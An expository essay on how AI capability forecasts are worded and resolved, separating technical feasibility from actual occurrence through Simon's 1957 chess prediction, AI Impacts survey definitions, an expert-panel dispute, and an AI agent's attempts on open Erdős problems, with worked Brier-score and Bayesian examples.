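# Resolution criteria for AI capability forecasts: what is possible and what happens

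## Two questions a forecast can ask

A forecast about artificial intelligence (AI) can predict when a task will become technically possible for a machine or when somebody will get a machine to do it. Forecasters often write down one date but mean the other. The difference matters when the deadline arrives, because whoever rules on the forecast can usually check only what happened. That depends on the state of the technology and on which projects people chose to pay for, test and publish.

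One of the oldest AI forecasts has this problem. On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon, an economist who had become a pioneer of AI, gave the banquet address at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The address was joint work with Allen Newell and was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). The two had recently helped to write a program that found proofs for theorems in logic. Based on that and a few similar programs, Simon made four predictions for the next ten years: a computer would become world chess champion, a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about such programs.

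### The chess prediction

Simon's chess prediction includes an exception that many retellings leave out. He gives computers ten years to produce a world champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition", according to the transcription in Conversable Economist's *1957: When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020). Sullivan's mailing-list post *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* (1997) has the same wording.

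The exception separates ability from permission. If a chess federation barred machines from its tournaments, a machine could not take the title even if it were the strongest player on earth. Simon and Newell evidently saw that the event might not happen for a reason unrelated to how well computers play. But they made an exception only for a ban, and not for the case in which machines are allowed to compete but nobody puts in the work to build a good enough one.

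The deadline passed in 1967 with no computer close to winning the title. ChessBase rates the programs of 1970 at roughly 1400, the level of an ordinary club player, and according to *ComputerChess History* only the best machines played master-level chess in the early 1980s. In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue won the first game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match 4–2 (Horgan, *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*). Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½ (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata 1997, *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue*) on 11 May 1997 (Hoekenga, *Mind over Machine*), almost forty years after the address.

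### The lack-of-effort excuse

Simon had explained the miss before the match took place. In *Herbert A. Simon*, an interview for the magazine *Omni*, Stewart (1994) confronted him with the rosy predictions of AI researchers. Simon claimed success for his other three predictions and conceded only chess, where he was "off by a factor of four". He said chess would take 40 years instead of 10, which turned out to be almost exactly right. His "alibi" was that he had expected an exciting field to draw a huge increase in effort on computer chess, "and there wasn't".

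After Deep Blue's win, Simon also regarded the prediction as vindicated and the error in its date as small, according to Gobet's obituary, *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)*. Hans Berliner, who built chess programs at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in a remembrance reprinted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* that Simon used to tell him such predictions mattered because they galvanised a field towards important goals. In an e-mail exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

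People still use the alibi that too little effort was made. If it is right, Simon made two forecasts in 1957, one about what a given effort would achieve and an unstated one about how much effort people would make, and only the second was wrong. Even so, anyone who had relied on the prediction would have been just as wrong. The alibi also fits badly with the claim that the prediction was meant to galvanise the field, since by Simon's own account it did not galvanise the field enough.

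There is some evidence for this. Simon's group was not trying to produce a champion. He told Stewart that their first chess program was a study of how people play, and Gobet also says that Simon did not aim to build strong programs for their own sake. Deep Blue had a dedicated team, custom chips and a grandmaster as consultant. Simon and his co-author Toshinori Munakata argued in 1997 that most of the gain between the two Kasparov matches came from added chess knowledge, because the machine's speed had only doubled, which let it look ahead by a fraction of one further move. If they were right, a year of concentrated work turned a clear loss into a win.

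But Deep Blue also examined some 100 million positions a second according to Simon and Munakata, or 200 million according to the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan in the same article. No laboratory in 1967 could have bought that speed at any price. Berliner recalled that the program behind the prediction had never played a tournament game and had shown serious weaknesses against people billed as champions of various kinds. He had read about it at the time and laughed. A larger effort would probably have brought the date forward by some years, but it is very hard to believe that it would have brought it forward to 1967. Nobody can test that claim, because Simon never said how much effort he had counted on.

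### Questions, criteria and proxies

Today's forecasters try to settle such matters in advance with resolution criteria. A forecast question is a question about the future that people answer with a probability, a date or a number, and that somebody later settles. Its resolution criterion is the rule that decides whether it counts as "yes", "no" or void, or which date or number it receives. Simon and Newell's exception works as a rough criterion for "void".

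Even carefully written questions sometimes have to be voided. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) built a system that wrote 1,499 forecast questions, and had an expert settle 100 of them by hand. The expert voided three, two because the source named in the criterion did not publish the required data, and one because a US government shutdown had halted data collection. On Metaculus, a forecasting site where people write the questions, about 8% have historically been voided.

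Small changes in wording can move the outcome by years, and the chess prediction has been reworded several times. Rapaport remembered it as a prediction that a computer would beat the champion. *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, an encyclopedia entry, says a computer would beat "a grand master". That had already happened by 1989, when an interviewer in Chess History's *Chess and Computers* named two top grandmasters who had lost to machines. At the slow pace of championship chess, a computer first beat Kasparov in a single game in 1996 and in a match in 1997. The actual prediction was that a computer would *be* champion, and Sullivan pointed out that no major chess organisation had recognised the 1997 match as a title match. Crocker (1997), replying on the same list, thought it was too early to claim the prize because IBM's team had tuned Deep Blue to beat one man, and it would probably have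 lost in the preliminary rounds of a real championship.

The music prediction shows how much a forecaster can loosen a criterion when he is also the judge. The written standard was music that critics accept as having "considerable aesthetic value". In 1994 Simon said he had played records of computer compositions to several professional musicians without telling them what they were hearing. They found the pieces aesthetically interesting, and he counted that as passing the test. But he had already reported in the 1957 address that a competent judge found a computer's music "aesthetically interesting", so by his later standard the prediction was close to true when he made it.

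Most criteria rely on a proxy, a checkable event or score that stands in for the ability the question is meant to track. A match against Kasparov and a chess rating are both proxies for playing better chess than any human. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, recall that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the first edition of their AI textbook, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards and extended the line to correctly predict 1997 as the year a program would beat the world champion. It helped that chess has a rating scale everyone accepts, and that the trend already reflected people's effort, since it recorded what they had achieved with their actual budgets. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that no comparable scale exists for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better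 and more cheaply than human workers.

A criterion for present-day AI also has to address the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory, maps or instructions during a test. The same model can fail with one harness and pass with another, so if the criterion doesn't mention the harness, people can dispute what passed. Deep Blue raises a similar question because its large stored library of openings could count as part of the player or as an aid.

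### Keeping score

Once questions have outcomes, the usual measure of a forecaster is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no":

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ the probability given to question i, and oᵢ its outcome. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

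A hypothetical forecaster in the early 1990s gives an 80% chance that a computer will beat the world champion in a match by the end of 1997, and a 30% chance that a computer will hold the official title by then. The match question resolves "yes", for a squared error of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and the title question resolves "no", for a squared error of (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. Her Brier score is the mean of the two, 0.065.

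If she had instead reasoned that a machine able to beat the champion is effectively the champion, and had given 80% to both questions, she would have scored 0.64 on the title question and 0.34 overall. That is worse than the 0.25 she would have scored by answering 50% to both. Her view of chess computers is the same in both cases, but her second score is worse because she didn't ask whether anyone would enter a machine for the title and whether the organisers would let it play.

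A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. Bosse and colleagues point out that it takes outcomes on many questions to tell a sound forecast of 70% from a poor one of 60%. Simon's prediction has no Brier score because he attached no probability to it. If he had said 90%, he would have scored 0.81, where lower is better.

### What has happened and what could have

Four terms help distinguish the two kinds of forecast. A milestone is *feasible* when a named kind of actor could achieve it within a stated time and budget if that actor tried. An *attempt* is a serious project aimed at the milestone, with enough skill, money and time to reach it if it is feasible. *Occurrence* means that somebody has achieved the milestone in a way that meets the written criterion. The *harness*, as above, is the software around a model during a test. It matters here because "the model can do it"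 often means "the model can do it with this harness". By these definitions, Simon and Newell's own chess program was not an attempt at the championship, because it had a different aim.

If something has happened, it was feasible, at least for the people who did it and with the resources they had. But feasible things don't always happen, so a "no" on whether something happened leaves open whether it was feasible. In 1989, for example, Kasparov called the idea of a computer champion ridiculous and said that he would never be beaten. His loss in a single match refuted this. No event could refute in the same way the opposite claim, that a machine champion was feasible by 1967, because nobody had made the attempt.

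In terms of probability, and assuming a criterion that really captures the ability, the chance that the milestone occurs by a given date is a product:

P(occurrence) = P(feasible) × P(attempt, if feasible) × P(recorded success, if feasible and attempted)

A forecaster who is 90% sure the technology will exist, but gives an attempt only a 40% chance and recorded success 80%, should put 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 29%, on the event. A colleague who gives the technology 50%, an attempt 72% and recorded success the same 80% also gets 29%. An occurrence question will give them identical scores whatever happens, even though they disagree deeply about AI. The formula also fails in the other direction when the criterion is a loose proxy, because the question can resolve "yes" without the ability, which was in effect Crocker's complaint about Deep Blue.

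Which answer a person needs depends on how they will use it. Someone preparing for a dangerous AI ability, such as breaking into a power grid's computers, needs to know whether it is feasible, because defences take time to build and the first attempt may be a real attack. The absence of past attacks offers little reassurance if the reason is that nobody with the means has yet wanted to try.

Someone planning for job losses needs a forecast of occurrence, because a machine that could do a job displaces nobody until an employer installs it. Simon made this distinction in 1960. People often quote his claim that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the originals of many early AI forecasts, shows that the sentence begins with the word "Technologically". The next one begins with "Economically", and in it Simon expects people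 to keep the jobs in which their relative advantage is greatest, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. The best-known modern estimate is also about feasibility. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne projected, in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' summary, that 47% of jobs were "susceptible" to automation in the coming decades, which is not a forecast of 47% unemployment.

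Both kinds of question can mislead. The answers to occurrence questions depend on people's choices as well as on the technology. A string of "no" outcomes can make forecasters look too optimistic about AI when they were actually wrong about budgets, and a sudden increase in funding can make a cautious forecaster look like a poor judge of the science. Feasibility questions can excuse any failed forecast, because someone who predicted an ability that never appeared can say that it was possible but nobody tried to build it.

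People still excuse failed forecasts by pointing to a lack of effort, sometimes with good reason. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* saw no further progress on the video game StarCraft since 2019 and said that "a year of concerted effort" might change the verdict, but considered this speculative. This was a fair point, because the survey had defined "feasible" by what a leading laboratory could do within a year if it chose to. Simon had no such definition to support his excuse. A forecaster who wants to use it honestly has to say before the deadline how much effort the forecast assumes, or make the question conditional on an attempt.

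## What "feasible" has to specify

When AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed machine learning researchers about future AI, it tried to specify whose effort a forecast assumes and how much. The *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* counts a task as feasible if one of the "best resourced labs" could carry it out in under a year, should the lab choose to. AI Impacts told respondents to ignore whether any lab would choose to. Each respondent got four tasks, drawn at random from a list. Half estimated the chance that each task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years, and the other half estimated how many years it would take for that chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

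### An actor, a time limit and a choice

The actor is any one of the best resourced labs, so a task can count as feasible even if no university could do it. But the definition doesn't specify whether these are the best resourced labs of 2016 or of the date in question. Most people would probably assume the second, which means a forecast for 2036 includes a guess about how much money and hardware the leading labs will have by then. The choice clause removes only the final decision, whether to take on this particular task. Earlier decisions about buying chips, collecting data and funding general research still affect the answer.

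The definition allows a year for the work, but it isn't obvious whether that year starts or ends on the stated date. Deep Blue beat Kasparov on 11 May 1997, so IBM's team evidently could do it within a year of mid-May 1996. Taken literally, then, the definition makes the milestone feasible by mid-May 1996 at the latest, a year before it happened. Someone who thinks the work has to be finished by the stated date would say May 1997. The example also assumes that the lab can start from what it already has, since IBM's team had been building chess machines for years.

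The definition also doesn't specify a budget, permitted methods or required reliability. Some of the task descriptions fill these gaps. For the board game Go, the machine may train on only as many games as the best human players have played, which AI Impacts put at perhaps 50,000 for the champion Lee Sedol, compared with a hundred million for the program AlphaGo. The Lego task excludes specialised robots, and the StarCraft task requires a win at least half the time. Other descriptions leave more open. For example, a machine must fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee".

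Suppose that in June 2026 a leading lab could build a special folding machine in ten months for $60 million. The machine would match the employee's speed and neatness but crumple one garment in twenty. The table changes one condition at a time. All figures here are invented.

| What changes | New condition | Time needed | Feasible in June 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Leading lab, one year, any budget or machine | 10 months | Yes |
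| Actor | A university group | 4 years | No |
| Time limit | Six months | 10 months | No |
| Budget | At most $20 million | 20 months | No |
| Methods | Only a general-purpose robot with two arms | 18 months | No |
| Reliability | At most one crumpled garment in 200 | 15 months | No |
| Placement of the year | Finished by June 2026 | 10 months | No, not until April 2027 |
| Choice clause | Some lab must intend to do it | 10 months | No, if no lab wants a folding machine |

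Each change turns the "yes" into a "no", although the state of robotics is the same in every row. Two respondents who agree completely about robots could therefore give different answers. Most of these differences are too small to matter for a forecast fifty years ahead, but they matter a great deal when scoring the 2016 task forecasts at their deadlines.

### How likely success has to be

The word "could" in the definition needs clarifying, because a lab that tries may fail. The philosophers Geoffrey Brennan and Nicholas Southwood address this in their account of political feasibility. Roughly, they hold that something is feasible for an actor that would be reasonably likely to succeed if it tried. If a government has never tried to end homelessness, the fact that people are still homeless doesn't show that ending it is infeasible.

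AI Impacts' choice clause serves the same purpose as "given that it tried", but AI Impacts didn't say how likely success must be. If the best lab has a 30% chance of finishing the folding machine within a year, one respondent may put the chance that the task is feasible at 30%. Another may answer 0%, reasoning that a lab that would probably fail can't do the task. Neither has misread the question. They differ over how to treat the lab's chance of completing the project, which is separate from how often the finished machine crumples a shirt.

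A common objection to this kind of account is that an actor may be unable to bring itself to try. A woman terrified of spiders would easily pick one up if she tried, but she can't make herself try. The account implies that picking it up is feasible for her, which seems wrong. Organisations can be in a similar position. A lab may have all the engineers it needs to build a folding machine, but also have investors who would dismiss any director who spent a year on it.

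Whether a forecast should assume that someone will attempt a project depends on what the forecast is for. AI Impacts wanted to know about technology, so the assumption makes sense there. But a particular company may be unable to commit to a project, and a forecaster who assumes the attempt will then overstate what that company can do next year.

### Asking for more than one date

A forecasting question can account for effort by asking about several levels of it. In a 2009 survey of AI researchers, published in 2011, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel asked for dates under different levels of funding. Two dates from the same person show how much the forecast depends on money. Someone who says 2040 with current funding and 2038 with ten times as much thinks the obstacle is mostly scientific, while someone who says 2040 and 2025 thinks the date depends mainly on funding. If Simon had given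 two dates for chess in 1957, people could have checked his later excuse against them.

AI Impacts asked respondents how much less progress there would have been over the previous decade if AI research had received half as much funding. The median answer from 68 people was 40% less. For half as much researcher effort, the median of 71 answers was 30% less. If the first figure also held for the future, halving funding would slow progress to 60% of its normal speed, and a milestone ten years away would take almost 17 years (10/0.6). A forecast that doesn't specify funding could therefore be off by almost seven years even if it is right about the science.

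These figures are rough, though. Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked the same kind of question in the 2023 round of the survey (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024) and got far more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected. They suspected that some respondents had misunderstood the question.

Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) separates the questions in another way, by asking experts in its foresight surveys for two dates for each technology, one for its technical realization and one for its realization in society. Respondents can account for their doubts about cost, law and public acceptance in the second date. Seeing both questions side by side also gives them less reason to confuse the two than seeing one question with an instruction to ignore the other.

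But the two designs solve different problems. A date for technical realization still depends on people doing the work, so it can slip if nobody pays for it. Specifying funding levels addresses that but doesn't separate a working prototype from widespread use. To cover both, a survey would have to ask for technical and social dates at each funding level, and few respondents would have the patience for that.

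### The sixty-nine-year gap

To keep the use of machines out of its broadest questions, AI Impacts reminded respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption". One of these questions concerns full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and another concerns HLMI. Both exclude cases in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and neither uses the definition with the lab and the year.

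If respondents had followed the instruction and taken the definitions literally, FAOL should have come before HLMI or at about the same time. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do all the tasks in any job, including coordinating the others. HLMI also covers tasks that belong to no occupation, which can only make it harder to reach. The 2016 wording, reproduced in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, also supports this order. Respondents had to say when they expected HLMI to exist, whereas FAOL required only that machines "could be built" for any occupation.

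The forecasts came out in the opposite order. Grace and colleagues report that in the 2023 round, researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116. The 10% dates were 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL. Different random subsets of respondents answered the two questions, 1,714 people for HLMI and 774 for FAOL, so the gap doesn't show that any individual was inconsistent. But two large random groups from the same population should agree on average, and their 50% dates were 69 years apart.

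The gap has appeared in every round. The figures up to 2023 come from the journal version of the same paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025).

| Survey round | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The 2024 figures come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, and its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* confirms the number of respondents. Both dates moved closer, and the gap between them is the smallest so far. The researchers who ran the survey still say they don't know why it is so large.

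Portfolio also reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the survey, because these companies publish less and less at the conferences and in the journal from which it draws its sample. This is a problem for a definition based on the best-resourced labs, because the survey probably misses many of the people most likely to know what such a lab could do in a year.

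### Why the dates differ

One explanation is that respondents ignored the instruction and read FAOL as a forecast of adoption. Grace and colleagues considered this possible in the 2024 preprint, based on their experience testing the questions. The phrase "full automation of labor" sounds like it describes an economy in which nobody works. In one of the two versions used in 2016, AI Impacts also asked how likely it was that full automation of labor "will happen" within a given number of years.

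The answers to that version fit this explanation well. In 2016, the median respondent gave a 10% chance of HLMI within 20 years, but a 0.01% chance of FAOL. This thousandfold difference makes sense if respondents were picturing every employer in the world replacing its staff by 2036.

However, the gap also appears in the version without the words "will happen". In that version, AI Impacts reminded respondents about feasibility twice in the questions on occupations, once with the definition and again when asking them to name a job that would be among the last to become automatable. The median respondent still expected a 50% chance of HLMI in 40 years and of FAOL in 90.

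The second explanation is that thinking about particular jobs changes people's forecasts. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to forecast when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. The HLMI group was not asked to do this. AI Impacts gives the following median times to a 50% chance for that same version of the 2016 survey.

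| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 |
| Surgeon | 30 |
| HLMI (every task) | 40 |
| AI researcher | 50 |
| Full automation of labor | 90 |
| A job among the last to be automated | 100 |

The AI researcher is the most telling entry, because one group expected automating this one job to take ten years longer than the other group expected for every human task. Slow adoption is a poor explanation, since AI labs and university departments employ these researchers and would presumably be among the first to use a machine that did the work better and more cheaply. It seems more likely that respondents know this job well and could picture its difficult parts, while "every task" gave them nothing as specific to picture.

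Having to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated may have had a similar effect. In 2023 the most common suggestions were computer and mathematical occupations (91 answers) and the sciences (77), so many respondents apparently thought of work close to their own. This also weakens another explanation in the preprint, that people include physical work when they think of occupations but leave it out when they think of tasks. If physical work explained the late dates, more respondents should have named physical jobs such as plumbing.

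A third explanation can't account for much of the gap. Only the HLMI group was told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so the FAOL group could allow for wars and other catastrophes. To lower a 10% chance to 0.01%, respondents would have needed to be about 99.9% sure that a disaster would stop AI research within 20 years. This calculation is approximate because it compares medians from two groups, but no plausible estimate of that risk is close to 99.9%.

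Framing can also shift forecast dates without changing a question's meaning. In 2023, people who gave years for fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate. AI Impacts used both formats for HLMI and FAOL, so this effect doesn't explain why the forecasts for the two differ.

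Some of the gap may also come from how AI Impacts processes the answers. It fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averages the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps call for judgement. The median respondent who answered for fixed years in 2016 gave FAOL only a 3% chance within 50 years. A 50% date for such a person has to be extrapolated far beyond their answers and depends heavily on the shape of the curve. But the fitting didn't create the gap, since the raw medians of 40 and 90 years involve no curves.

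Thinking about concrete jobs probably explains a good part of the gap, and if some people read FAOL as adoption, that would explain more. In the corresponding passage of the journal version, Grace and colleagues no longer mention the adoption reading. They keep the list of occupations and the assumption about science as possible causes, and say they don't know the answer.

An experiment could separate the two main explanations. AI Impacts could show a random half of respondents the list of jobs before the HLMI question, and ask another group for two FAOL dates, technical and social, as the Japanese surveys do. If the list causes the gap, the HLMI date should be later among respondents who see it. If adoption causes the gap, the technical FAOL date should be much closer to the HLMI date. Until someone runs this experiment, people who quote 2047 as the year researchers expect machines to outperform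 humans at everything should also quote 2116.

### A dispute over an expert panel

A longer definition doesn't necessarily prevent these problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and other experts. In one question, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and told the panel to consider capabilities, not adoption. It counted a capability as achieved if an AI system existed that could do the work about as reliably as professionals did in 2025, and if the computing cost no more than a suitable professional's salary for the same working time.

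This supplies two of the details missing from AI Impacts' definition of a feasible task, reliability and cost, though it covers only the cost of running the system, not of building it. It also changes the question by requiring the system to exist. If a lab could build a machine within a year but never does, AI Impacts would count the task as feasible, but the institute would not count the capability as achieved. Forecasters who are told to ignore whether customers adopt a system therefore still have to predict whether a developer will decide to build it.

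Bouchard (2025) criticized the question in detail in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2025. Her first objection was that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress: AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes load the dishwasher. Panelists had no option for anything slower. Bouchard thought this might anchor their expectations too high, and cited the gap between forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) as evidence that wording can matter a lot.

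Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied in the same thread, noting that such posts are not official positions of the institute. He said that panellists chose the scenario "best matching" reality, so the slow one also covered anything slower, and that they could understand this. He also said that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, and that other questions covered the full range of outcomes. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, added that the answers didn't look as if most panellists saw the slow scenario as a high bar. Bouchard answered that nobody can measure the effect of a wording from one version of a question. She was right, though this doesn't show that the effect was large here.

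Her other objection had a clearer result. The institute had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, but it reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. These are different quantities. Someone who is certain that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario and someone who thinks 30% is only the most likely share would both answer 30%.

The probability of rapid progress and the share of panellists expected to choose the rapid scenario can be equal. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 51% chance, and expects the whole panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and nobody to choose it otherwise. The average share she expects is 0.51 × 100%, or 51%. But the most likely share is 100%, and the question didn't specify whether to report the average or the most likely share. Murphy at first defended the use of probabilities. He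 agreed to add the words "best matching" and to clarify in the paper that the panel's own later judgement would settle the question. Another forum user, titotal, then pressed the same point, and by 2 December the institute had revised the report. It had originally given a 23% chance of rapid progress, and now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

The revision corrected how the institute reported the answers, but panellists can still read the scenarios differently. Bouchard thought the slow scenario described something close to human-level general AI. Murphy said some people thought AI had already reached that scenario in 2025. Another commenter, tobycrisford, found this hard to believe and said it would make only slightly more sense if the scenario described what AI can do rather than how people use it. Murphy confirmed that it did and called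 the distinction "absolutely central".

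## The steps between possible and recorded

A task can be feasible for years before a question about it resolves "yes". Somebody has to attempt it, the attempt has to succeed, the people behind it have to publish the result, and a judge has to accept it under the written criterion, all before the deadline. Splitting "recorded success" into its separate steps gives a longer version of the earlier product:

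P(yes) = P(feasible) × P(attempt, if feasible) × P(success, if attempted) × P(publication, if successful) × P(acceptance, if published)

Each factor assumes that all earlier steps have happened. The figures in the worked examples below are illustrative, but the losses at the later steps are real and sometimes large.

### From 700 problems to four

Mathematics offers a rare case in which somebody counted the losses between what was possible and what was recorded. A public website by Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists more than a thousand problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. From 2 to 9 December 2025, a Google DeepMind team working with university mathematicians ran an AI research agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems then marked "open". *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

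| Stage | Problems left |
|---|---|
| Attempted | 700 |
| Aletheia's own checker rated the answer potentially correct | 212 |
| Mathematicians could grade the answer as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct for the problem Erdős meant | 13 |
| Apparently new | 4 |

Most of the loss in the upper rows comes from wrong answers, while the loss further down comes from judging which correct answers count. Fifty correct answers were excluded because they solved a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five by the first version of the paper, and to four in a revision, as the team and outside experts found earlier solutions in the literature. Feng and colleagues call this literature check the longest and most arduous part of the work.

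The table doesn't give a success rate for AI on unsolved problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, warns that the 13 include solutions that Aletheia merely found in the literature, and that nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open. Sawhney and Sellke explain in their section of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that "open" on Bloom's site roughly means that at least one mathematician searched the internet for a solution and didn't find one. OpenAI's GPT-5 found published solutions to ten such problems. Feng and colleagues traced the answer to another problem to an offhand remark in a 1981 paper. Its authors seemed unaware that they had settled an Erdős problem, and nobody recorded the remark as a solution for more than forty years.

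A judge can also reject a correct solution because of a condition in the criterion. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested five AI models on 68 open conjectures that Bloom had picked as especially interesting and difficult. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model in the test, was credited with resolving two conjectures, and the other four models with none. In the same run, Astra also produced a verified disproof of a third conjecture, which dates back to 1931. But the harness had tracked Astra's spending at an older model's lower prices, and at the correct prices the disproof had cost $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score. A question on whether any model would score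 at least three out of 68 would therefore have resolved "no".

Publication is harder to study, because outsiders rarely learn what a company has not disclosed. Levermore (2023) scored some of the 2016 survey's forecasts, counting only milestones that somebody had publicly met, and noted that labs might have reached others without announcing it.

### How long the delay lasts

The same steps determine the date on which a question resolves "yes":

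date of "yes" = date of feasibility + wait for an attempt + length of the attempt + time to publish + time to judge

Suppose that attempts at a feasible task start at random, at an average rate of 0.2 a year, and that each attempt takes a year and succeeds. Publication and judging take no time. The average wait for an attempt to start is 1/0.2, or 5 years, so the mean delay between the task becoming feasible and the success being recorded is 6 years. With 2 attempts a year, the average wait is half a year and the mean delay is 1.5 years. With the same technology, a task that becomes feasible in January 2030 would be done, on average, in January 2036 at the lower rate and in the middle of 2031 at the higher one.

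The delay also varies a lot around its mean. At the lower rate, half of such tasks would be first attempted within about three and a half years, but 5% would still be untried after fifteen. If a task is already feasible when a five-year question opens, the attempt has to start within the first four years for the question to resolve "yes". The chance of that is about 55% at the lower rate and above 99.9% at the higher rate.

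Failures add more delay when attempts are rare. If half of attempts succeed, the mean delay grows from 6 years to 11 at the lower rate, but only from 1.5 years to 2 at the higher one.

The rate can change quickly. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found the ten published solutions, and Feng and colleagues describe a sharp increase in attention to Bloom's list. Within two months, their own team had spent about a week trying every open problem on it. An obscure video game may never get that kind of attention, even if it has become easy for a machine to learn.

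The Aletheia team delayed publication until the end of January 2026 to check its results, and in the meantime other people solved some of the same problems. If a forecasting question had required publication by 31 December 2025, Aletheia's solutions would not have counted, even though the team already had them.

### Learning from a "no"

A forecaster who wants to know about the technology has to reason backwards from the outcome. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how far to go. Let p be the probability, before the outcome is known, that the task is feasible in time, and let c be the chance that a feasible task gets through all the later steps before the deadline. If the criterion is sound, an infeasible task can't resolve "yes". Then:

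P(feasible, given "no") = p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

With an 80% prior probability of feasibility, a 25% chance of an attempt and a 90% chance that the remaining steps go well, c is 22.5%. A "no" then lowers the probability of feasibility from 80% to 0.62/0.82, or about 76%. If the chance of an attempt is 95% instead, c is 85.5%, and a "no" lowers the probability of feasibility to 0.116/0.316, or about 37%.

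It helps to know whether anyone tried. If the chance of an attempt doesn't depend on feasibility, a forecaster who learns that nobody tried should stay at 80%, while one who learns that a serious attempt ended without a "yes" should drop to about 29%. The 76% is a weighted average of the two, and it is close to 80% because probably nobody tried. Anyone who closes a question with a "no" could make that answer far more useful by noting whether anyone tried.

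A series of "no" outcomes can also be weaker evidence of infeasibility than it seems. If a feasible task had an independent 22.5% chance of a "yes" each year, five annual "no" outcomes would lower the 80% probability that the task is feasible to about 53%. But the years are rarely independent. If nobody attempts a task in the first year because nobody finds it interesting, probably nobody will in the fifth year either, and the later outcomes add almost no evidence.

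### Learning from a "yes"

A "yes" calls for the same kind of reasoning when the criterion is a loose proxy. Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether AI can do original mathematical research, and the question asks whether an AI will solve a problem marked "open" on Bloom's site. She gives the broad ability a 30% chance. If it exists, she expects a "yes" with 60% probability. If it doesn't, she still gives a "yes" 20%, because a team could run a weaker system on hundreds of obscure problems until an easy one falls. After a "yes", her probability for the broad ability is

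(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18/0.32, or about 56%.

How far a "yes" should move her estimate depends on how much more likely a "yes" is with the ability than without it. Here it is three times as likely. If the criterion also accepted solutions found in the literature, the chance of a "yes" might rise to 80% with the ability and 60% without it, and a "yes" would raise her estimate only from 30% to 36%. A stricter criterion would make a "yes" rarer but much more informative. If it lowered the two chances to 50% and 5%, a "yes" would raise her estimate from 30% to 81%.

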